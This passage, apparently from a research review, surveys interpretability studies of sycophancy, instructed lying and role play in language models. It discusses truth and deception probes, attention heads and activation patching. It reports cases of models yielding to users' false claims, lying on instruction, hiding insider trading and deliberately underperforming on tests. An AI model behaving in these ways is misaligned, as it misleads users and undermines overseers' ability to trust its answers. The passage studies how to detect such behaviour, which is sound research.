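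Each layer's attention part has several *heads* that run in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. Pandey tested whether the same heads respond to a user's mistake and to a false statement standing alone. The experiments used twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user proposed a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked "Am I correct?" In the other, the model had to label a right or wrong answer to a different question as true or false.

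For each head, Pandey compared its average output at the last token of the prompt when the proposed answer was wrong, $\bar v^{+}$, with its average output when the answer was right, $\bar v^{-}$. The head's importance is the length of the difference once the head has written it into the residual stream:

$$w_{l,h} = \big\| W_O^{(l,h)}\,(\bar v^{+}_{l,h} - \bar v^{-}_{l,h}) \big\|_2 .$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into a residual-stream vector. Pandey ranked the heads separately for the two kinds of prompt and kept the top $K$ of each ranking, with $K$ about the square root of the total number of heads. Two random sets of $K$ heads would share about one. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13. In Phi-4, the two top-40 lists shared 16. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%,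 with a median of 67%.

Some of this overlap is generic, because certain heads are active in almost any task. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task for Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't involve judging correctness, 5 of the 15 heads still matched. With a replacement task that did involve it, 13 matched, so most of the overlap does seem to concern right and wrong answers.

Pandey set the output of the shared heads to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. On this reading, when a user's claim is wrong, the heads normally carry a signal of the error to the part of the model that determines whether it contradicts the user. But the nearly unchanged accuracy counts slightly against the claim that the two tasks share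 a mechanism. Pandey selected these heads partly because they respond to false statements, yet the model classifies such statements equally well without them, so it must have another way to judge them.

Silencing had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B. The model initially agreed with every mistaken user in the test, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after, the level expected from guessing, so this result can't show that silencing left the model's knowledge intact. The shared heads affect agreement in both models, but they reduce it only in Gemma.

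Using the overlap as evidence about sycophancy has a further problem. The ranking compares users who are wrong with users who are right, regardless of how the model replies. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the mistaken users, so the signal in its heads may come largely from conversations in which it detected the mistake and objected. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it agreed with every mistaken user, which left no objections for a probe to learn from. Pandey fitted a logistic regression probe on that model's conversations to separate wrong users from right ones, froze it, and applied it to the true and false statements, where its AUROC was 0.85. The probe might still have picked up how readily the model agreed. The same test gave 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

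The shared signal doesn't seem to be a general marker of agreement either. Pandey had models agree or disagree with contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction they wrote was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in absolute value. By comparison, the average similarity between mistaken users and false statements was 0.43 to 0.81 for the leading heads, depending on the model. A probe fitted on factual errors would therefore detect little when a model agrees with someone's opinion to please them.

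### The missing peak in a large model

If a model works out the right answer and then overrides it, the right answer might show up in the middle layers and fade towards the end. Pandey looked for this with the logit lens, measuring at each layer the gap between readings from conversations where the model corrected the user and those where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B the gap peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the final layer, so the peak was 127% above the final value. In Mistral-7B the peak was 89% above the final value. In Llama-3.1-70B the gap grew all the way to the last layer.

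Pandey suggests that the override is still present at 70 billion parameters but spread over many layers. Consistent with this, replacing the output of 57 shared heads with its average had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-70B, whereas removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points. However, the lens result is equally consistent with the large model having no late override. The peak in the small models shows that agreeing and disagreeing conversations differ most in the middle layers, but this could happen even if the right answer was never ahead in the conversations that end in agreement, so the peak is weaker evidence of an override than it looks.

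Falsehoods can be easier to detect in larger models even if there is no peak. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) took pairs of factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as the branch of the armed forces in which someone served, and turned them into conversations. The user states the claim, the assistant agrees, and a probe classifies the claim as true or false. For seven Qwen2.5 models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the probe's error, defined as $1-\text{AUROC}$, fell with model size $N$ roughly as $A N^{-\alpha}$. The same formula fitted the plain true-or-false version, where the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056. Wu and Wei wrote the assistant's agreement themselves and used base models, which have had no training as assistants. Their result shows that the falsehood of an endorsed claim becomes easier to detect as models grow, but not that a model that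 produced the agreement itself would have represented the claim as false.

### A frozen probe that follows the panel

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) obtained much less encouraging readings in *Not Just RLHF*. They chose 400 multiple-choice humanities questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right letter a probability above 0.8 on each of these questions without pressure. For each question, they picked one wrong letter in advance. Then either an insistent user asserted that letter, or three other language models argued for it in short written responses. The three models' responses appeared in the user's message, in the model's own earlier turns, or in the output of a tool the model had supposedly called. Every prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter.

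For each layer, Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a four-way linear probe to predict the right letter from the activations just before the answer. They trained it on the unpressured prompts, then applied it unchanged to the pressured ones. If pressure only made the right letter harder to identify from the activations, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy well below 25% means that pressure has shifted the probe's predictions towards wrong letters.

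| Source of pressure | Activations nearer the wrong answer (layer 25) | Accuracy of the frozen probe (final layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Three unattributed views, weak arguments | 10.25% | 88.5% |
| Three unattributed views, persuasive arguments | 35.75% | 63.0% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Unanimous panel, in the user's message | 75.75% | 18.8% |
| Unanimous panel, in the model's earlier turns | 97.75% | 1.5% |
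| Unanimous panel, in tool output | 98.0% | 0.8% |

The middle column gives what Kumarappan and Mujoo call *yield*, which they measured by checking whether the activation at layer 25 was closer to the typical activation for the wrong letter than to the one for the right letter. Yield doesn't count the answers the model gave, and because it comes from the same unpressured prompts as the probe, the two columns aren't independent checks on each other. The model's output did change, though, with the average probability of the right letter falling by 0.764 when the panel was in the user's message.

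The 35.5% accuracy for a single user is above chance, but it averages over questions on which the model kept its answer and questions on which it agreed with the user. A probe that simply followed the model's answer could produce this figure by being right on the first group and wrong on the second. We would need the probe's accuracy on the second group alone to know what it reads when the model agrees.

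Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find the layers where the pressure takes effect. They copied the vector at the last position from the unpressured run into the pressured run, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 10 to 12 had no effect on the answer. At layer 14 the probability of the right letter rose by 0.289, at layer 16 by 0.668, and from layer 18 onwards copying restored about 97% of the probability lost under pressure. So the pressure reaches the last position between layers 14 and 18 and adds little later. In these layers, patching the attention output recovered part of the loss, while patching the MLP output recovered almost nothing. This makes sense if the damage comes from information that attention brings in from the panel's text.

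Another intervention provides evidence against the idea that the right answer lies intact beneath the wrong one. At layer 25, Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted a multiple of the average difference between pressured and unpressured activations. The wrong letter's probability fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the right letter's rose by only 10.5, and the rest went to the two letters nobody had proposed. If the right answer had been fully formed at that layer and only outweighed by the wrong one, the subtraction should have restored more of its probability. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the features of ordinary reasoning.

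Yielding to a panel may also not count as dishonesty. The panel may have persuaded the model, as may the prompts that Ren and colleagues excluded from their benchmark. Agreement among three sources is ordinarily some reason to change one's mind, and a model usually does well to trust its tools. Some of the behaviour looks like a crude weighing of testimony. When the prompt displayed three views, the line "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X" produced a yield of 82%, but "100 out of 100 sources" produced only 65%. When the panel was in the user's message, replacing one member with a dissenter who argued for the right answer cut the yield from 75.75% to 5.25%. The arguments mattered much less in tool output, where deliberately weak ones gave a yield of 99.75%. If the model has changed its verdict, a probe that follows the panel is reading the activations correctly.

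### Where the user's opinion enters

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of a single user's opinion through the layers of language models. It puts sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, including on questions they would have got wrong anyway. Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

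Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer they rescaled the scores of the four letters so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. Without an opinion in the prompt, the right answer's score rose above the others between layers 16 and 19. When the prompt included a user's opinion, the user's answer rose above the others instead, and the right answer was not strongly preferred at any layer. The curves look more like the opinion prevented a preference for the right answer than like it overrode learned knowledge, as Wang and colleagues describe it, because the lens shows no earlier preference for the right answer to override. Their patching experiment adds little on this point because in Llama they swapped activations at layer 32, the last layer, which comes close to swapping the answers themselves.

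The logit lens can only detect information that is already in the form of an output token. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, designed a comparison that can detect the user's opinion earlier. They kept science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a user named a wrong option. They ran each question in three versions: unchanged, with the user's wrong opinion, and with no opinion but two options' letters swapped. In the third version the model also gives a different letter, but only because the right answer has a new label.

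Chen and colleagues copied the last position's vector from the plain run into each of the other runs and measured how far the original answer came back. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the plain run's letter minus the score of the letter the model gives in the other run. The recovery at layer $l$ is

$$\bar\Delta(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}},$$

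which is 0 if copying changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery in the swapped-letter run stayed near zero up to layer 16 and then jumped, so the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. In the run with the opinion, recovery began around layer 12. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before any answer did.

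Two sets of heads account for this. Some early heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, matter only when the prompt contains an opinion. Patching the four most influential reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%. Later *answer retrieval heads* matter in both comparisons. Chen and colleagues refitted linear probes on the output of individual heads in each condition. The retrieval heads strongly encoded the right answer in the plain run and the user's wrong answer in the run with the opinion. The opinion heads encoded the user's answer but did not strongly encode the right one. They appear to hold a pointer to the option the user prefers. Copying their output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's false answer only about a fifth as much as copying a retrieval head's output did.

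Neither of Pandey's hypotheses, in its simple form, fits this account. The model can retrieve the right answer, but the user's opinion changes what it retrieves, so the heads that would have passed on "Canberra" pass on "Sydney". Chen and colleagues also question what Pandey's heads represent. Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones, so they probably reflect whether a claim is true, whereas the opinion heads reflect what the user said.

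When the user gave a vaguer challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several heads specific to this kind of pushback strongly encoded the original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The correct answer is decodable while the model abandons it, much as the registered-but-overridden hypothesis predicts. But the heads may encode "(D)" because the model's first answer is in the transcript, and not because the model still judges D to be true.

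These tendencies exist before post-training, the supervised and reward-based stage that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their assistant versions in four families, using questions that both versions could answer. Across three kinds of panel pressure, the base model yielded at least as often as the assistant in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the panel appeared in the model's own turns, Qwen2.5-7B yielded 92.0% of the time before post-training and 37.9% after. Chen and colleagues likewise found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were already present in its base version. In their experiment, however, post-training more than doubled the effect of the assistant's strongest opinion heads and left the retrieval heads almost unchanged. It is therefore unclear whether post-training makes models more or less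 deferential overall, and this may well depend on whether the pressure comes from one person or a panel.

### How both probe results could be right

Pandey's probe can apparently detect that a user is wrong, while Kumarappan and Mujoo's probe outputs the same wrong answer as the panel. The two findings are compatible, but the explanation here is an inference from how the experiments work, and neither paper tests it.

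Pandey's probe distinguishes false claims from true ones, while Kumarappan and Mujoo's chooses among four letters. A model's activations might encode that "Sydney" is wrong without encoding "Canberra" at the position just before the answer.

The fitting data also differ. Kumarappan and Mujoo fitted their probe only on questions to which the model was confidently giving the right letter, so the labels don't distinguish the correct letter from the one the model is about to give. If the probe learned to read the upcoming letter, its accuracy would fall sharply whenever the model was about to give the panel's answer, even if another probe could still recover the truth. This happened to Jayabahu's probes, which were fitted on conversations with allies, when they were applied to conversations with rivals. In Pandey's Qwen3-8B experiment, the model agrees even when the user is wrong, so the upcoming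 answer is a poor substitute for the label.

The depth of the probed layer probably contributes as well. The 0.8% comes from the final layer, while Pandey's probe read activations about 85% of the way through the network. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Kumarappan and Mujoo located the damage at layers 14 to 18 of 32, well before the 85% point.

A probe's result also depends on where in the text it is applied. In the panel prompts that Kumarappan and Mujoo used, the question and its four options come before the panel's responses, so the responses can't affect the activations over the question. If the model had begun to work out the right answer there, a probe at that position would detect it even if the panel later persuaded the model completely. That finding would be true but of very little interest, because nobody had made the error yet. It matters more whether information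 about the truth is present after the false claim, and whether it reaches the position where the answer forms.

A more decisive experiment would train the four-way probe on both pressured and unpressured prompts, with the true letter as the label, and report its accuracy at each layer on only the questions where the model gave in to the pressure. If the probe failed on these questions, that would support the view that pressure stops the right answer from forming at the last position. If it succeeded, that would show that the correct letter is still decodable there and that the frozen probe was tracking the answer the model gave.

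### Reading the agreement itself

A probe can also be trained to detect when a model is giving way, which is easier than detecting whether it still represents the truth. Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and fitted probes to separate conversations in which it abandoned a correct answer from those in which it stood firm. A probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time. The model often apologises when it gives way, so the probe may partly have recognised an apology in the text. But pushing selected attention heads away from the sycophancy direction also reduced reversals, from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

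Genadi and colleagues found that only 32% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for truthfulness, a smaller overlap than in any of Pandey's models. Pandey attributes the difference to the two studies' prompt formats, and argues more generally that probes fitted on the full residual stream pick up features specific to one task and therefore transfer badly. Pandey uses this argument to explain why Ying and colleagues found that factual probes miss sycophantic falsehoods. The argument seems hard to reconcile with the success of Pandey's own probe, which, according to the method description, was an ordinary logistic regression on the full residual stream.

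In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) examined when models that write out their reasoning before answering start to favor a user's wrong answer. The study used four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from school science exams, and each model had to answer them correctly more than half the time in neutral conditions. In the test, a user mentioned a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before a given sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counts as a *sycophantic anchor* if including it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

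In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer to a question about what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model's reasoning at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. The logarithm of the probability ratio between the correct answer and the user's answer was +5.4, but it fell to −2.4 after a sentence that mentioned the village. This is a single, well-chosen example, but it shows a model switching from the right answer to the user's in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it.

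Duszenko's linear probes distinguished sycophantic anchors, sentences that committed the model to agreeing with a mistaken user, from sentences that committed it to the correct answer, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%. He also found that sycophancy built up during the reasoning rather than being settled by the prompt. A probe at the end of a reasoning model's prompt may therefore be reading activations from before the model started to agree with the user. A correct probe reading at that point would not show that the model still "knew" the truth when it answered.

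### Why a sycophantic model is a poor stand-in for a trained liar

In all these experiments the pressure comes from the prompt, which usually also contains the false answer. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues identified work by pointing to that answer. A model trained to give false answers may have no such answer in its prompt. It would then have to produce the falsehood from its weights, perhaps by retrieving the right answer first and then avoiding it, or perhaps by retrieving something else from the start. Patching or silencing the opinion heads can't distinguish these cases, because there is no user opinion for them to carry.

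Prompting also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. The same weights give the right answer when the user's claim is removed, so any failure of the probe must come from how the prompt changes the activations. Further training, by contrast, can change how the model represents the facts as well as what it answers. Pandey's comparison of models before and after retraining gives evidence on whether the sycophancy signal persists, but that retraining mostly made the models less sycophantic and did not teach them falsehoods.

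Finally, base models defer to a panel without ever having been rewarded for it. They may do so because they are trained to predict text, in which people who have just heard three sources agree tend to go along with them. Training that rewards dishonesty differs because it can favour whatever internal changes make the false answers more reliable. Ordering the model to lie is the closest a prompt can come to this, and it at least rules out the possibility that someone has persuaded the model.

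## Probe readings under instructed lying, false examples and role play

A prompt that instructs a model to lie gives no argument for a false answer and usually doesn't name one, so the model has to find a wrong answer itself. On true-or-false questions, guessing would be right about half the time, so a model that is right less than 5% of the time is almost certainly working out the truth internally and reversing it. It is less clear where the reversal happens, and whether a probe fitted on honest answers still works beyond that point.

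### Where an instructed lie reverses the truth

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for the reversal in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an assistant model with 80 layers. They used only easy statements, which a much smaller model could label correctly with a probability above 85%. When the large model lied about a false statement, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!", so its first word did not reliably show its answer. The experimenters therefore wrote the start of the reply, ending in words like "The statement is definitely", so that "True" or "False" would come next. With these openings, the best honest prompts gave over 95% correct answers and the best lying prompts often gave less than 5%.

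Campbell and colleagues then gave the model an honest prompt and trained a logistic regression probe on each attention head's output at the last position to predict whether the statement was true. When they applied the same probes to a lying prompt, some in the early and middle layers were still right about 90% of the time. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as little as 10%, and probes refitted on the lying prompt had weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction to the originals. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result in layers 19 to 23.

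A probe that reads the upcoming answer would also be expected to score 10%. The honest prompt can't separate that answer from the truth, and neither could Jayabahu's conversations with allies. Campbell and colleagues accept that what flips might be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something tied to the answer words. They found that attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so the flip comes long before the model writes its answer. This counts against the crudest version of the last possibility, but a model could compute the answer "False" many layers before converting it into a word.

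Activation patching pointed to the same layers. Copying the attention output of layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 positions, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads from those layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, raised accuracy on science facts from 4.4% to 83%. Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts. On other topics with the same prompts, accuracy after patching ranged from 40% for inventions to 72% for companies, so patching still helped, but often fell well short of restoring honesty. When they patched only the last position, accuracy on science facts reached only 8.8%, which suggests that much of the relevant processing takes place over earlier tokens. Like the heads that Pandey linked to sycophancy, these few heads clearly affect the answer. The experiment doesn't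 show what information they carry, because the copied outputs come from an honest run on the same statement and may simply contain the honest answer.

Newer models vary widely in how well they follow instructions to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told seven models to assess statements incorrectly. On plain factual statements, accuracy fell to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, but only to 60% in Llama-3.1-70B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Counting every answer under the lying prompt as a lie would therefore mislabel most of Mistral-7B's answers.

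Long and colleagues also fitted probes in the two models that followed instructions most reliably, to predict the answer that the prompt called for. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, whether the prompt asked for truth or lies. They infer that the models still represent the facts and that later layers reverse the output. However, they fitted separate probes for each prompt. When the prompt asks for lies, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the required answer also predicts the truth if its sign is reversed. The results therefore show that truth can be decoded under both prompts, but not that its representation stays the same. When Long and colleagues broke Llama's activations down into a large set of sparse features, the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15, which is rather early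 if the reversal happens in later layers.

### Why a deception probe is not a truth probe

Instructed lying also offers an easy way to build a lie detector. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) placed each of a set of true scientific statements in the model's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at every token of the statement except the last five, presumably because an unfinished sentence could still turn into a lie. They then trained a logistic regression probe on these activations to tell the two instructions apart, and scored new responses by averaging the probe's output over each response's tokens.

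The probe was tested on Llama-3.3-70B in situations where the model deceives to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cut-off set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would produce just under 100 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

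This deception probe measures something different from a truth probe because every statement in its fitting data is true. Both halves of a pair have the same wording, so the label depends only on the instruction, and the probe cannot learn what distinguishes a true statement from a false one. If a model instructed to deceive says something true, the probe may well flag it. Jayabahu found that probes fitted on instructions did not consistently rank the model's actual lies in the ally-and-rival game.

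Such a probe might instead detect obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests this with questions like "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong reply, "[11]", follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-pair probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.170. A truth probe fitted on plain statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary scored even lower, at 0.070. Assistants learn both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so a probe may fail to separate truth from obedience even when its training data contains no instructions.

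The remedy resembles Jayabahu's. The researchers added questions on which the prompt forces the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer as true or false. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test, which is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break this link. Ying and colleagues similarly report that probes fitted on ordinary kinds of truth did poorly when a true answer went against the user's expectations, but a probe fitted on all their domains did well on every one.

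### False examples in the prompt

A prompt can also lead a model to state falsehoods by giving it false examples, without instructing it to lie. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 worked examples of classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. In the misleading prompts, they permuted the labels consistently, for example by labelling every positive text "negative". They then used the logit lens to see which label each layer predicted.

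Accuracy rose through the early layers with both correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged sharply between the two conditions at what Halawi and colleagues call a *critical layer*, which for GPT-J came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy after incorrect examples from 37.4% to 47.7% over 14 tasks. Removing only the late attention heads helped as much, while removing only the late MLPs hardly helped. In the bigger GPT-NeoX, the gain was under one percentage point.

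The heads responsible attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. For a positive text, such a head attends to the word "negative" after previous positive texts and makes that word more likely. Removing the five strongest of these *false induction heads* from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct.

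This is better evidence for an override than most probe results, because the logit lens shows the middle layers favouring the right label in a form the model could have output. It is less clear that the final answer is a falsehood, because forty consistent examples arguably define a new task in which "negative" means positive, and the model may only be following that convention. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the sentiment labels with "A" and "B", stopping early gave accuracy no better than chance, so the middle layers seem to rely on the ordinary meanings of the original words.

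Ravfogel and colleagues studied false statements of fact. Their one-layer transformer learned from sequences such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British", each made of two subjects with an attribute after each. With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. With many possible attributes, recognising the kind of sequence from the first attribute reduces the average prediction loss on the second by an amount that approaches

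$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

At $\rho = 0.99$ this comes to only 0.08 bits, but the network still learned to separate true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of the network, Ravfogel and colleagues could work out how the separation arises. After reading subject $x$ and attribute $y$, attention adds the vector

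$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big)$$

to the residual stream. Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, $e$ and $u$ are the vectors for input and output tokens, and the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is correct, then $g^{-1}(y)=x$ and $g(x)=y$, so the two terms in each bracket largely cancel. If $y$ is wrong, nothing cancels. The squared length of the vector is therefore smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ after a true statement. The network next rescales the whole activation to a standard length, which amplifies everything else in it when $\zeta$ is short. The prediction of the next attribute comes out confident after a true statement and flatter after a false one, and the rescaling also makes the two cases linearly separable.

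Llama-3-8B shows the behaviour that this account predicts, although nobody has shown that it uses the same mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then shifted the activations at layer 11 in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore affects the output here, whereas Jayabahu's best-reading direction barely did. On this account, though, the direction controls how confidently the model uses its stored facts, and that confidence could fall without any change to the facts.

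### Role play with historical characters

A model that plays a historical character may assert falsehoods that were once respectable. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses such roles to test whether role-playing changes more than the model's output. The main model is Llama-3.3-70B, with Qwen3-8B as a check. The 15 characters include Charles Darwin, Thucydides and Marie Curie, as well as five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a probe that tracks only the facts should score them alike.

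The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person, the period and the limits of their knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning used LoRA on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, and then trained it on self-descriptions in that voice.

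The model adopted the character's identity in 100% of test answers with the system prompt, 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, and about half with 32 in-context examples.

For comparison, the study includes models with *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. These models were fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, and 6% to 12.6% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, depending on the model.

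The truth probe was a logistic regression fitted on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. The researchers put each test statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token. They used the same probe for both prompting methods and refitted it on each fine-tuned model. Because they had fitted the probe on text without chat formatting, they checked whether it still worked in chat format. In Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30, so the results from layer 56 are more reliable than those from the earlier layers.

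A system prompt raised the scores of the character's beliefs relative to those of the rejected falsehoods by 0.86 in the probe's raw units at layer 56, and 32 in-context examples raised them by 0.46. This was mostly because the beliefs' scores fell less than those of the other statements. The beliefs stayed close to the rejected falsehoods and did not move to the true side. In Qwen, replacing the examples with facts from other characters' lives eliminated the effect. In Llama, those shuffled facts still produced about three quarters of it, but the researchers ran that control at layer 30, where the probe is unreliable.

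For the fine-tuned models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also challenged each model's false claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked follow-up questions whose answers depend on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift of the probe score towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
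|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figure for Open Character Training is the shift relative to falsehoods that the character would have rejected, while the other two figures compare the model before and after training. The figure for emergent misalignment covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, which shifted the most. Ordinary factual falsehoods shifted by only +0.01.

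Persona fine-tuning thus resembles prompting, even though it changes the weights. The model talks like Darwin but usually backs down when someone questions the aether. Emergent misalignment goes deeper and also rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new probes was 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. The frozen probe showed a larger shift than the refitted one (+0.48 against +0.29 for denial of atrocities), so refitting doesn't explain the shift. Even so, a shift of +0.28 is little more than a quarter of the distance from the average falsehood to the average truth.

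The behavioural tests only partly support the probe. When challenged, the persona fine-tuned models were somewhat more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores (correlation 0.21). The emergently misaligned models defended falsehoods of every kind at high rates, including ordinary factual ones whose probe scores had hardly changed. Some of their apparent conviction must therefore be a general reluctance to back down.

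The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for these probe scores and behaviours, and caution that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. A claim about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than a random falsehood does, so a probe that tracks coherence might also produce the gap under prompting.

### When the model produces the role's falsehoods itself

Another limitation is that the statements came from the user's side of the conversation, and the model might never have made them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead uses 8,916 answers that three models gave while playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A false answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers as an ordinary assistant.

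The first comparison was between truthful answers under the assistant prompt and false ones under the character prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.862, but it could have reached that score by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character prompt, its score dropped to 0.438. A truth probe fitted on statements in chat format fell only from 0.899 to 0.885, and the probe trained with forced wrong answers fell from 0.980 to 0.976. So the truth remained decodable while the model played a flat-earther, but not every probe could recover it. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on tests for three confounders (obedience, likelihood and the character's beliefs), but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Evidently there are other confounders that nobody has identified.

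Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found the opposite with longer role play. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions after a conversation in which the assistant makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally declares itself a god. They had also used answers from an "opposite day" prompt, which tells the model to reverse its answers, when building the probe, so its readings should not simply have tracked the expected reply. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones on basic science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about chakras, where the model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories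 presented as fiction had much less effect.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* also covers Gemma 3 27B, and its best probe never fell below 0.900 on that model, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The conversations of Lampinen and colleagues run over many turns, whereas the character prompts are about a sentence long. The probes also differ in their fitting data and in where they read. One reads at the word "Yes" or "No", and the other at the end of the reply. Fitting the forced-answer probe and applying it at each turn of the chakra conversation would show whether the representation reverses or only the older kind of probe fails.

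### What a prompted lie can stand in for

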